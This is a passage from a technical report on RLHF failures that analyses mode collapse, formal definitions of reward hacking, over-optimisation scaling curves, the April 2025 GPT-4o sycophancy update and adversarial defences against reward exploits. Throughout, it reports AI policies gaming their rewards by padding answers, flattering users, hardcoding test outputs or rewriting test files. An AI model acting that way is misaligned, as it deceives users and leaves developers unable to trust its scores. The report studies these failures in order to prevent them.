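A theorem in Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, seems to contradict this. They train one model to slip errors into mathematical solutions and another to catch them, and want to show that the first won't keep producing the same error. The optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential, which is always positive. So if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

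The theorem is true, but it doesn't rule out mode collapse. The policy that gives one answer 98.3% of the time still gives the other some probability, as does the policy that makes one answer 10⁴³ times as likely as another. A language model gives every possible token some probability anyway, so even a badly collapsed model meets the theorem's condition. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero.

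A more useful guarantee follows from the same formula. Since Z(x) is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest score,

π⋆(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−(r_max − r(y)) / β)

If scores run from 0 to 1, training at β = 1 can make an answer at most 2.7 times rarer than it was under the reference model. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000 times, and at β = 0.001 it has more than 400 digits. The penalty therefore protects variety when β is large compared with the differences between scores, but barely does so when β is small.

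Juneja and colleagues also add a separate entropy bonus. According to a derivation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a bonus of weight η replaces β in the exponent with β + η and makes the reference model's influence more even. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, a bonus of η = 0.1 would reduce the majority answer's share from 98.3% to 88.4%, which is still well above 60%.

### How early winners pull ahead

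The random-number runs collapsed further than the optimum required, and the way training proceeds may explain why. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. The policy has an adjustable number z for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities p. Raising the expected reward by small steps changes each z at the rate p·a, where a is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. The log of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their z values, so

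d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Each update is proportional to the answer's current probability, so the more common of two equally good answers gains faster. Suppose two correct answers, each worth 1, have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer worth 0 has 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, but their updates are 0.10 and 0.06. The equation gives a rise in the ratio of their probabilities from 5 to 3 at the start to about 9 to 1 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.1%.

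Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that whichever answer has the larger update early on will dominate. Their equation doesn't support the second claim when rewards differ. If a common answer earns 0.9 and a rare one earns 1.0, then once the other answers have disappeared, the average reward lies between the two. The common answer therefore has a negative advantage, and the rare one gains on it. With exact averages, the better answer eventually dominates. But real training estimates the averages from small samples, so a rare answer may never be sampled and never get an update of its own.

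Random sampling also breaks ties between equally likely outputs. If a model that gives 1 and 2 equally often happens to produce more correctly formatted 2s in an early batch, 2 gets the larger update, appears more often in the next batch and is reinforced again. This would explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on 2.

Sinha and colleagues tested their account on a grid with several equally good regions. On the two-dimensional version, which has four such regions, GRPO concentrated on only one, even with an entropy bonus. The regions are symmetric, so differences in reward cannot explain why it favoured that one.

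A KL penalty counteracts this process by pulling the ratio back towards the reference model's. According to Sinha and colleagues, developers have to tune it carefully. Even without the penalty, collapse is not inevitable over a training run of normal length. The Olmo RL-Zero models that Karouzos and colleagues measured were trained without a KL penalty and lost only 7% of the base model's diversity.

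### What the data contribute

Collapse can also begin in the data. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the examples to the model, so it strongly penalises the loss of any kind of answer that the examples contain. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a lower bound. If a kind of answer makes up a share a of the examples and the model gives it with probability b, the divergence is at least

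a·log(a/b) + (1−a)·log((1−a)/(1−b))

For an answer that makes up 40% of the examples, the bound is 0.97 when the model gives that answer 1.7% of the time and 3.0 when the model gives it 0.01% of the time. The bound grows without limit as this frequency, b, approaches zero. But it doesn't stop the model from losing answers that the examples leave out. A model can match a narrow set of examples perfectly and still be narrow, as the Olmo Think models were.

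Preference training starts from this narrow model. Suppose supervised fine-tuning has left a 95/5 split between two answers of equal quality. If people like them equally, the optimum keeps that split at every β. For the optimum to give both answers equally often, 95% of people must prefer the rarer one at β = 1, but only 57% at β = 0.1. A strong penalty thus preserves the imbalance left by the supervised data, while a weak one can correct it but turns small majorities in people's preferences into large majorities in the model's outputs.

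The raters' shared tastes add to the effect. A small group of raters, such as InstructGPT's contractors, may agree with one another more than the public does. If 60% of the public but 70% of the raters prefer an answer, training on the raters' preferences instead of the public's cuts the alternative's share of the policy's output from 1.7% to 0.02% at β = 0.1, but only from 40% to 30% at β = 1.

An AI judge, with its low noise and strong bias, could be worse in this respect, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistent choices as strong preferences. If the public is split 60/40 but a judge picks the same answer 99 times out of 100, the reward model learns a reward gap of 4.6 instead of 0.405. Even at β = 1, the policy then gives that answer 99% of the time. Unlike collapse with a correct reward model, this happens because the reward no longer reflects what people want.

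Developers can identify which of these causes is responsible by repeating the training with one thing changed. If the reference model is already narrow, the supervised data are responsible. If the policy settles on a different answer with each random seed, chance early in training probably decided the outcome. If it settles on the same answer every time and becomes more varied as β rises, the score gaps are the likely cause, and developers can then check whether the raters or the judge exaggerated them.

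## What reward hacking is and why learned rewards invite it

Reward hacking, unlike mode collapse, requires a reward that is wrong somewhere. By the usual working definition, a policy hacks its reward when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Many researchers call the stage where the true reward falls over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

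The working definition doesn't specify how good the proxy must be initially, or from what level the true reward must fall. Two formal definitions differ on both points.

### Hackable and hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a property of two reward functions, so nobody has to train anything to check it. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

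J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected reward, and moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the policy worse. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns a higher score than another while leaving the owner worse off, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

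Very few proxies pass this test once a policy can mix its answers. Suppose a poor, a fair and a good answer have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy gives them 0, 0.6 and 1, which ranks all three correctly. A policy that gives the good answer 55% of the time and the poor one 45% has a higher true reward than a policy that always gives the fair answer (0.55 against 0.50), but a lower proxy reward (0.55 against 0.60). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that can randomise, an unhackable proxy is either constant, and so useless, or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies, but a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its set of possible policies is not finite.

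By this standard, almost every learned reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to reach. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by the outcome of training. The definition assumes a base policy, such as the SFT model, and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward on that policy's answers. Hacking has occurred if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Without the correlation requirement, training on the negative of the true reward would also count as hacking, though that reward is not a reasonable proxy.

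They tested this definition on a language model, using a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37 on the large model. Training on the small model with no penalty for diverging from the base policy lowered the score to 9.16, which is hacking by their definition. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty instead raised it to 16.81.

### A longer answer that some readers prefer

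A policy can count as reward hacking under one definition but not another. Suppose the base policy answers the sleep question in 60 words, and training on a reward model that scores longer answers higher makes the answer longer. Suppose also that 60% of readers want detail and 40% want brevity. The table gives invented figures for each group's satisfaction relative to the 60-word answer, and the true reward is the average over all readers.

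| Length | Proxy reward | Readers who want detail | Readers who want brevity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 words | 1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 600 words | 2 | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 words | 3 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

Lengthening answers to 250 words is not hacking, although it leaves 40% of readers worse off. Between 250 and 600 words, the proxy rises while the average benefit to readers falls, so this is hacking under the working definition. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this range as hacking, because readers are still better off on average than with the base policy, but they would count the 1,000-word answer. Skalse and colleagues would call the two rewards hackable even before training, because the 600-word answer scores higher than the 250-word one on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

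Whether long answers are reward hacking also depends on whose satisfaction counts. If the assistant serves only people who want brevity, even one extra paragraph is reward hacking. Anyone who claims that long answers are reward hacking therefore needs to state the true reward, and disagreement among readers is not by itself an error in the reward model. An experimenter can test whether readers want length itself by padding an answer without adding information and asking them to compare the two versions. If they choose the padded one, a reward model that favors length has learned their taste correctly, and a developer who still objects disagrees with the readers about the goal.

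### Bad goals, over-fitting and unit tests

A badly chosen goal can produce bad behaviour without reward hacking. If a developer wants short answers, measures length accurately and gets curt answers, the proxy matches the chosen goal. A more accurate reward model would not help, and the developer has to change the goal. In practice, it is hard to tell a badly chosen goal from reward hacking, because developers rarely write down the true reward in advance and may recognise what they wanted only after seeing the model's answers.

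Ordinary over-fitting happens when a model learns the quirks of its training examples and so predicts new examples of the same kind badly. Testing a reward model on comparisons held out from training reveals this. But those comparisons contain answers from the old policy, while hacking happens on answers from the new one, so a reward model can pass the test and still be hacked. The two problems are still related. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

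Gaming an automatic check fits the working definition but has a different cause. Suppose a policy must write a sorting function, which is tested on five lists. A program that stores the five sorted lists and returns them gets full reward but cannot sort any other list. The check applies its rule correctly, and a programmer who reads the program and the tests can see the problem and add more lists. A learned reward has no written rule to read, and its errors may lie anywhere among all possible answers, but new comparisons can correct them. Adversarial training that works by giving the reward model new data does not apply to a fixed test, which has no model to retrain.

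*AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between flawed reward signals, where developers must change what they reward, and loosely constrained training environments, where they must fix bugs, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. A policy that rewrites the test file falls in the second category, and Wang and colleagues put such cases in a separate class.

### Features that accompany quality

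Learned rewards are prone to hacking partly because quality is harder to detect than the features that accompany it. A reward model that detects useful advice imperfectly can predict labellers' choices better by also rewarding length, as with the padded sleep answers. Suppose it gives 0.5 points for each useful item and 0.3 points for every extra hundred words. The score works well on answers like those the labellers compared, because useful items and words increase together.

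The policy update can raise the reward without improving the advice, since three hundred words of padding add 0.9 points. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the padded answer's probability, relative to an unpadded answer with the same advice, by e⁹, or about 8,100.

Formatting works the same way, since headings and an authoritative tone often go with careful answers. Agreement does too, because people tend to approve of answers that confirm their views. Wang and colleagues call such traits survivor features, the ones that remain when training compresses many standards of quality into one number.

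The features may be ones a developer would not guess. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a recent open model from Alibaba's Qwen family against reward models based on human preferences. In one experiment, the model acted as a clinical counsellor and was trained against a reward model that had learned from psychologists' judgements. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In another, it wrote short stories, and by the end of training almost all of them contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

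One reply that opens with "Okay" does no harm, and neither does one galactic story. The problem appears only when many outputs share the same feature, which also reduces diversity across prompts. A single error in the reward can therefore cause both reward hacking and mode collapse. A better reward model would help with the galactic stories but not with the collapse in the 60/40 example.

### Errors where the comparisons run out

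Even a reward model with no favourite feature makes errors, and choosing high-scoring answers means choosing overrated ones. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a proxy X̂ = X + Z, in which X is the true quality and Z is independent noise. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = x̂ · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has half the variance of true quality, an answer that scores 3 is worth 2 on average, and the other point is noise. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes a policy look better than it is, but the true reward still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot explain a fall in the true reward on its own.

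A fall becomes possible when the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers that labellers compared. The reward model will overrate some unfamiliar answers and underrate others. The policy update makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors on underrated answers soon stop mattering. At β = 0.1, an answer that the reward model overrates by 0.5 points becomes 148 times as likely as an equally good one that it scores correctly.

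Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that connects the danger to distance from the base policy. For an interaction of a single prompt and answer, it reads

Δ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · (Δ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

Here Δ_true and Δ_proxy are the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward over the base policy's answers. The correlation between the two rewards on those answers is ρ. The χ² divergence is the average of π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) over the policy's answers, minus 1. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.25. If χ² is 25, it may have fallen by as much as 1.25. The same proxy gain therefore guarantees a true gain only if the policy stays close enough to the base policy. The bound gives the worst case, so the true reward may still have risen when χ² is 25.

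### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the whole rise and fall systematically, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and their curves remain the reference point for later studies. Measuring true quality with human labellers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

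They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, here without a KL penalty in most runs. For both methods they measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL(π ‖ π_init). For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so 1,000 samples give a KL of about 5.9. The gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed

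R_bon(d) = d · (α_bon − β_bon · d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α_RL − β_RL · log d)

The coefficient α gives the early gain in true reward per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. The β in each formula is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL of 4, which takes about 148 samples. Beyond a KL of 16, choosing by the proxy gives worse answers than not choosing at all. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

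The proxy score meanwhile kept rising, roughly linearly in d. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the loss caused by regressional Goodhart. They chose the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

As proxy models grew, their β coefficients fell smoothly, so gold scores peaked higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, contrary to the intuition that a more capable policy exploits a reward model sooner.

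Gao and colleagues tested the standard defence, a KL penalty, and found that at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as ending training early would. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds, the penalty helps a developer stop near the peak gold score but does not raise that peak.

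The gold standard is itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any error it shares with its smaller copies. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of stand-in and found that a policy could hack even their larger model with enough optimisation.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but no labels constrain the policy's probabilities for answers outside the training pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in DPO and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different losses on the same kind of pairs. It tested models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under several limits on the KL divergence, and found the same trends throughout. Quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model, in the same inverted U as before. Larger models were not tested because of limited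 compute. The gap between the preference data and what people want therefore remains even without a reward model.

More recent work has shifted towards the data and realistic tasks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not fit a scaling law to it. It adds that later researchers often took the reward model as given and did not ask how far training can safely move a policy from its starting point with a particular set of preference data.

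Baldo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a far newer model and human preferences instead of synthetic ones, measuring quality on outside benchmarks. In the counselling experiment, the reward model's score kept rising over 200 training steps, while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In the story experiment, the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The counselling model's clinical accuracy barely dropped from its peak (3.66 to 3.54 late in training), but its score for problems typical of AI-written conversation fell from 3.29 to 2.52. A benchmark that tested only clinical accuracy would not have detected most of the decline. These benchmarks are also proxies for quality, though the policy did not train on them.

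### Retraining the reward model on the policy's answers

If hacking happens where the reward model lacks data, one fix is to collect comparisons of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. Developers do this in rounds, which is called iterative RLHF. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this can make the problem worse, because the policy now helps to determine what the reward model learns. They call this failure alignment collapse, but it is a form of reward hacking, not mode collapse.

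They describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy, with parameters θ, moves first by producing answers. The reward model responds by choosing the parameters φ*(θ) that best fit the labels on those answers. If J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, then the policy's full objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

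dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only the first part, the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. It omits the second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term. This term measures how current answers change the reward model and how that change affects the policy's later scores.

They show that including the steering term amounts to training on an adjusted reward:

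r̃(x,y) = r(x,y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x,y)⟩

The vector I(x,y), known as an influence function, gives the change in the reward model's parameters if the answer y counted for slightly more in its training. The vector ḡ is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the policy's average score. Their product is positive when learning from y would raise the policy's future scores and negative when it would lower them. In a simplified version, in which the reward model learns true quality U directly, the adjustment is

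−(r(x,y) − U(x,y)) · ‖∇_φ r(x,y)‖²

The adjustment penalizes overrated answers and gives underrated ones a bonus, in proportion to how strongly the reward model would react to each. Without it, the policy moves towards one kind of overrated answer, and by the time retraining corrects that error, the policy has moved towards another kind.

Gauthier and colleagues infer that a policy with foresight would correct itself. This follows in the simplified version, where the labels are accurate and the formula includes the error of each answer. But the general term rewards higher future scores, not better answers. It would also give an answer a bonus if training on it would lead the reward model to overrate the policy's whole output, so the argument depends on labels good enough to prevent this.

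Their experiments show the loop in a toy problem. A policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, the point's true quality depended on its distance from a target, and a small neural network served as the reward model. Under standard training the policy first approached the target and then drifted away, while with the adjustment it reached the target. The drift largely disappeared when the reward model had layers of 256 units instead of 32, or when it kept training on all past answers instead of a recent sample. Both are ordinary measures that require no game theory.

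The evidence on language models is thinner. Gauthier and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 rounds of one prompt each, on answers of at most 32 tokens, with a frozen copy of a similar model supplying the "true" preferences. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, an AI judge preferred the adjusted model to the standard one in 63% of the decided comparisons, but that version calculated its adjustment from the true preferences, which no developer could do. A version that estimated the error from successive reward models won 55% of the decided comparisons, with 374 ties. These results show that the adjusted models did better, but not that the standard model got worse from round to round, which is what alignment collapse means.

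Baldo and colleagues provide independent reason to doubt that retraining the reward model is enough. They retrained theirs on the patterns their policy had exploited, and the new policy still hacked it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

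OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The model trains on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

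A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer and the user signal adds 0.6. With equal weights, flattery loses 0.4 points, and at β = 0.1 the optimum makes a flattering answer about 55 times rarer relative to a plain one. If the primary signal's weight is halved, flattery gains 0.1 points and becomes 2.7 times more common. These figures are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights.

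The checks before the release failed for a related reason. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal the update had added to the training reward, so a model trained to collect approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

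The case fits the working definition of reward hacking if the true reward is the behaviour described in OpenAI's published guidelines, which discourage sycophancy. If the true reward is users' approval in the moment, then the model did well at a bad goal. OpenAI chose the first reading when it withdrew the update. Its explanation is its own early assessment, and no published experiment removes the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs-up signal contributed remains unknown.

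## The argument that an adversary prevents both failures

An adversary that prevents reward hacking does not necessarily prevent mode collapse, because a policy can have either failure without the other. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Case | Proxy and true reward | Variety | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with collapse | Proxy rises, true reward falls | Low | A music model accompanies every melody with the same few safe chords |
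| Collapse without hacking | Both rise | Low | A policy nearly always gives the answer that 60% of people prefer |
| Hacking with varied exploits | Proxy rises, true reward falls | High | A policy pads its answers on a thousand topics, with different padding each time |
| Neither | Both rise | As high as it should be | A policy learns to answer in the right format and picks each random number equally often |

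The music model comes from *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to play chords under a melody that a person was improvising. The reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, so a model could score well by playing simple chords, which fit almost any melody. A musician who tried a model trained without an adversary complained that it kept giving "the same two chords".

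Wu and colleagues call this loss of diversity itself reward hacking. The term fits their case, since musicians want variety and the score left it out. But it does not distinguish repetition within one output from repetition across outputs. A reward that scores one performance at a time can penalise a chord that recurs throughout, because the flaw is in that performance. The reward in this experiment penalised playing a chord more than four times in a row, though a model can avoid the penalty by alternating between two chords. By contrast, when a million people get the same scarecrow pun, the repetition is not a flaw in any single answer.

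Scoring answers one at a time cannot measure that kind of variety. Suppose one policy always tells the scarecrow pun and another always tells a joke about a snail. Neither has any variety, but a policy that tells each joke half the time does. The mixed policy's expected reward is halfway between the other two, so a score that gives both of them zero for variety also gives the mixture zero. The definitions of reward hacking in the previous section all compare expected rewards, so they cannot capture this loss of variety. Anyone who calls every loss of variety reward hacking will look for a mistake in the score, but the score in the 60/40 case has no mistake.

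### What researchers call adversarial

Researchers use the word "adversarial" for at least four arrangements. One uses a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the policy's outputs from reference data. Wu and colleagues add a bonus of −log(1 − D(y)) to the policy's reward, where D(y) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that output y came from the reference data. The bonus is 0.11 when the estimate is 10% and 2.30 when it is 90%. The policy trains to raise this bonus while the classifier trains to lower it.

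A reward-model attacker instead looks for bad answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to write such answers. They add these to the reward model's training data as rejected answers and retrain it before training the policy that people will use. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged. Their attacker, the Hacker, looks for exploits while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to detect them. During ordinary RLHF, the Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers.

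Other methods consider the worst case over a set of possible reward functions instead of using a second network. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy on the reference model's answers. The policy maximises the lowest reward that any function in this set would give it. A formula identifies the worst function for each policy, so the adversary amounts to an extra term in the objective.

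By this standard the ordinary KL penalty is adversarial too, as Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) show in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. In this report's notation, their result for a single prompt is

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E[r − Δ], where Σ π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The adversary chooses a deduction Δ(y) for each answer, and the constraint requires it to offset deductions on some answers with bonuses on others. Its most damaging choice is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the KL penalty term in standard RLHF. Nearly all RLHF is therefore adversarial in this sense, including training that results in mode collapse and reward hacking.

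The remaining arrangement is a game between models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge gives a verdict. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024), an opponent writes prompts that the policy answers badly, and the policy trains on them. In self-play, two copies of a policy answer the same prompt, and the copy whose answer people prefer wins.

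Some methods combine these arrangements. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model to score a set of "golden" reference answers above the policy's own samples, while training the policy to raise the scores of its samples. The reward model therefore acts partly as a discriminator, but it also keeps training on the original human comparisons.

### The case against reward hacking, premise by premise

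The argument that an adversary prevents reward hacking fits the reward-model attacker best, and it needs five premises:

1. The policy reaches answers that the reward misjudges.
2. An adversary can find those answers.
3. Developers can label them as bad without knowing the true reward.
4. The repair also works on exploits that the adversary did not find.
5. The policy cannot exploit the adversary's own signal.

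The claim that the policy reaches misjudged answers is close to a mathematical result, since the optimal policy gives overrated answers exponentially more weight. How far a real training run goes is an empirical question, and the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues show that it can go far enough to matter. But the premise assumes that the reward model is at fault. If the labels favour flattery, an adversary that searches for the reward model's mistakes has nothing to find. Beigi and colleagues accept that failures arising from the preference data may need other remedies.

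Only experiments can show whether an adversary finds the misjudged answers. An adversary usually starts from the same kind of model as the policy and gets the same kind of training, so it should find many of the same exploits. But it is also trained to maximise a score, so it is prone to mode collapse too, which can weaken the defence against reward hacking. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* gives the adversary an extra reward for uncommon prompts, without which it could settle on a single prompt at equilibrium. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 attack examples to the reward model's training data made the final policy worse, and suspect that the examples were too alike.

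Labelling the answers is the hardest step. Suppose two possible true reward functions agree on every comparison labellers have made but differ on an answer no labeller has seen. A method that uses only those comparisons cannot label that answer correctly in both cases. Correct labelling is therefore impossible for some errors, but it may be possible for common ones if there is other evidence of them.

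For Bukharin and colleagues, that trace is disagreement between two reward models, r₁ and r₂. As long as an answer's r₁ score is above the starting model's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

r₁(x,y) − λ · r₂(x,y)

Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12. If λ is 10 and a piece of gibberish scores 3 on the model under attack and −1 on the other, the attacker's reward is 3 − 10 × (−1) = 13. If a flattering answer that both models overrate scores 2 on each, the reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18. The reward steers the attacker away from errors that the two models share, and models that learned from the same comparisons are likely to share many. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such errors. Disagreement between the models was a good sign of low quality only among the strange answers that the attacker wrote, where its correlation with quality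 was −0.70, compared with −0.05 among ordinary answers.

Beigi and colleagues look for signs of exploits in the list of numbers that the reward model computes for each answer before the final score. For each prompt, they find the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one. A Hacker answer counts as a likely exploit if it scores above the preferred answer but lies in a different direction. They list as a limitation that this method misses exploits that lie in the same direction as real quality.

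Cheng and colleagues judge an answer by its source, assuming that the golden answer is better than the policy's. This assumption is reasonable while the policy is weak. Once the policy writes better answers than those in the reference set, the same training teaches the reward model to penalise improvement.

Liu and colleagues avoid labelling and assume a correlation instead. In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, where ρ is that correlation and Δ_proxy the gain in proxy reward, the worst possible change in true reward is

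ρ · Δ_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Δ_proxy²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.26 if χ² is 9, but may have fallen by as much as 1.15 if χ² is 25. These figures are slightly better than the 0.25 and −1.25 that the older bound gives. The guarantee holds only if the true reward belongs to the assumed set and the policy gives no answer that the reference model would never give. A developer who cannot observe the true reward cannot measure its correlation with the proxy, ρ, and has to guess it.

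People could label the attacker's answers. Bukharin and colleagues credit Amodei and others with proposing, in 2016, a search for answers on which the reward model and human annotators disagree, but reject it as expensive. Human labelling would satisfy the premise where people can recognise a bad answer, but not where the exploit works by fooling them.

Whether the repair works on exploits that the adversary did not find is an empirical question, but an incomplete repair may achieve little because of the exponential factor. Suppose a reward model overrates padded answers by 3 points and flattering ones by 2.5. At β = 0.1, repairing the score for padding still leaves flattery with an advantage of e²⁵, about 70 billion to one, over an equally good plain answer, so the policy turns to flattery. The policy's behaviour depends on the largest remaining error it can exploit, so a repair that greatly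 reduces the average error can leave the amount of hacking almost unchanged.

A neural network may still learn something general from a few attacks, such as that strange text is usually bad. The evidence is mixed. The Auditor that Beigi and colleagues trained on flattery could also detect padding, but was much worse at detecting programs that game their tests. Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of three large reward models. One overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overrated long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. More encouragingly, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on hardened reward models drifted less from the reference model and that an AI judge preferred these policies.

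The claim that the policy cannot exploit the adversary's own signal is false if taken literally. A reward model's score plus a discriminator's bonus is another proxy, and Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable. A weaker version could still be true, namely that the adversary corrects each exploit before the policy gains much from it.

That version of the argument requires an adversary that keeps learning. Beigi and colleagues criticise a retrained reward model as "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". Yet they freeze their own Auditor during RLHF, arguing that it has already been trained against a Hacker that tried to evade it. A frozen Auditor is also a fixed signal, and only experiments can show how long it stays effective.

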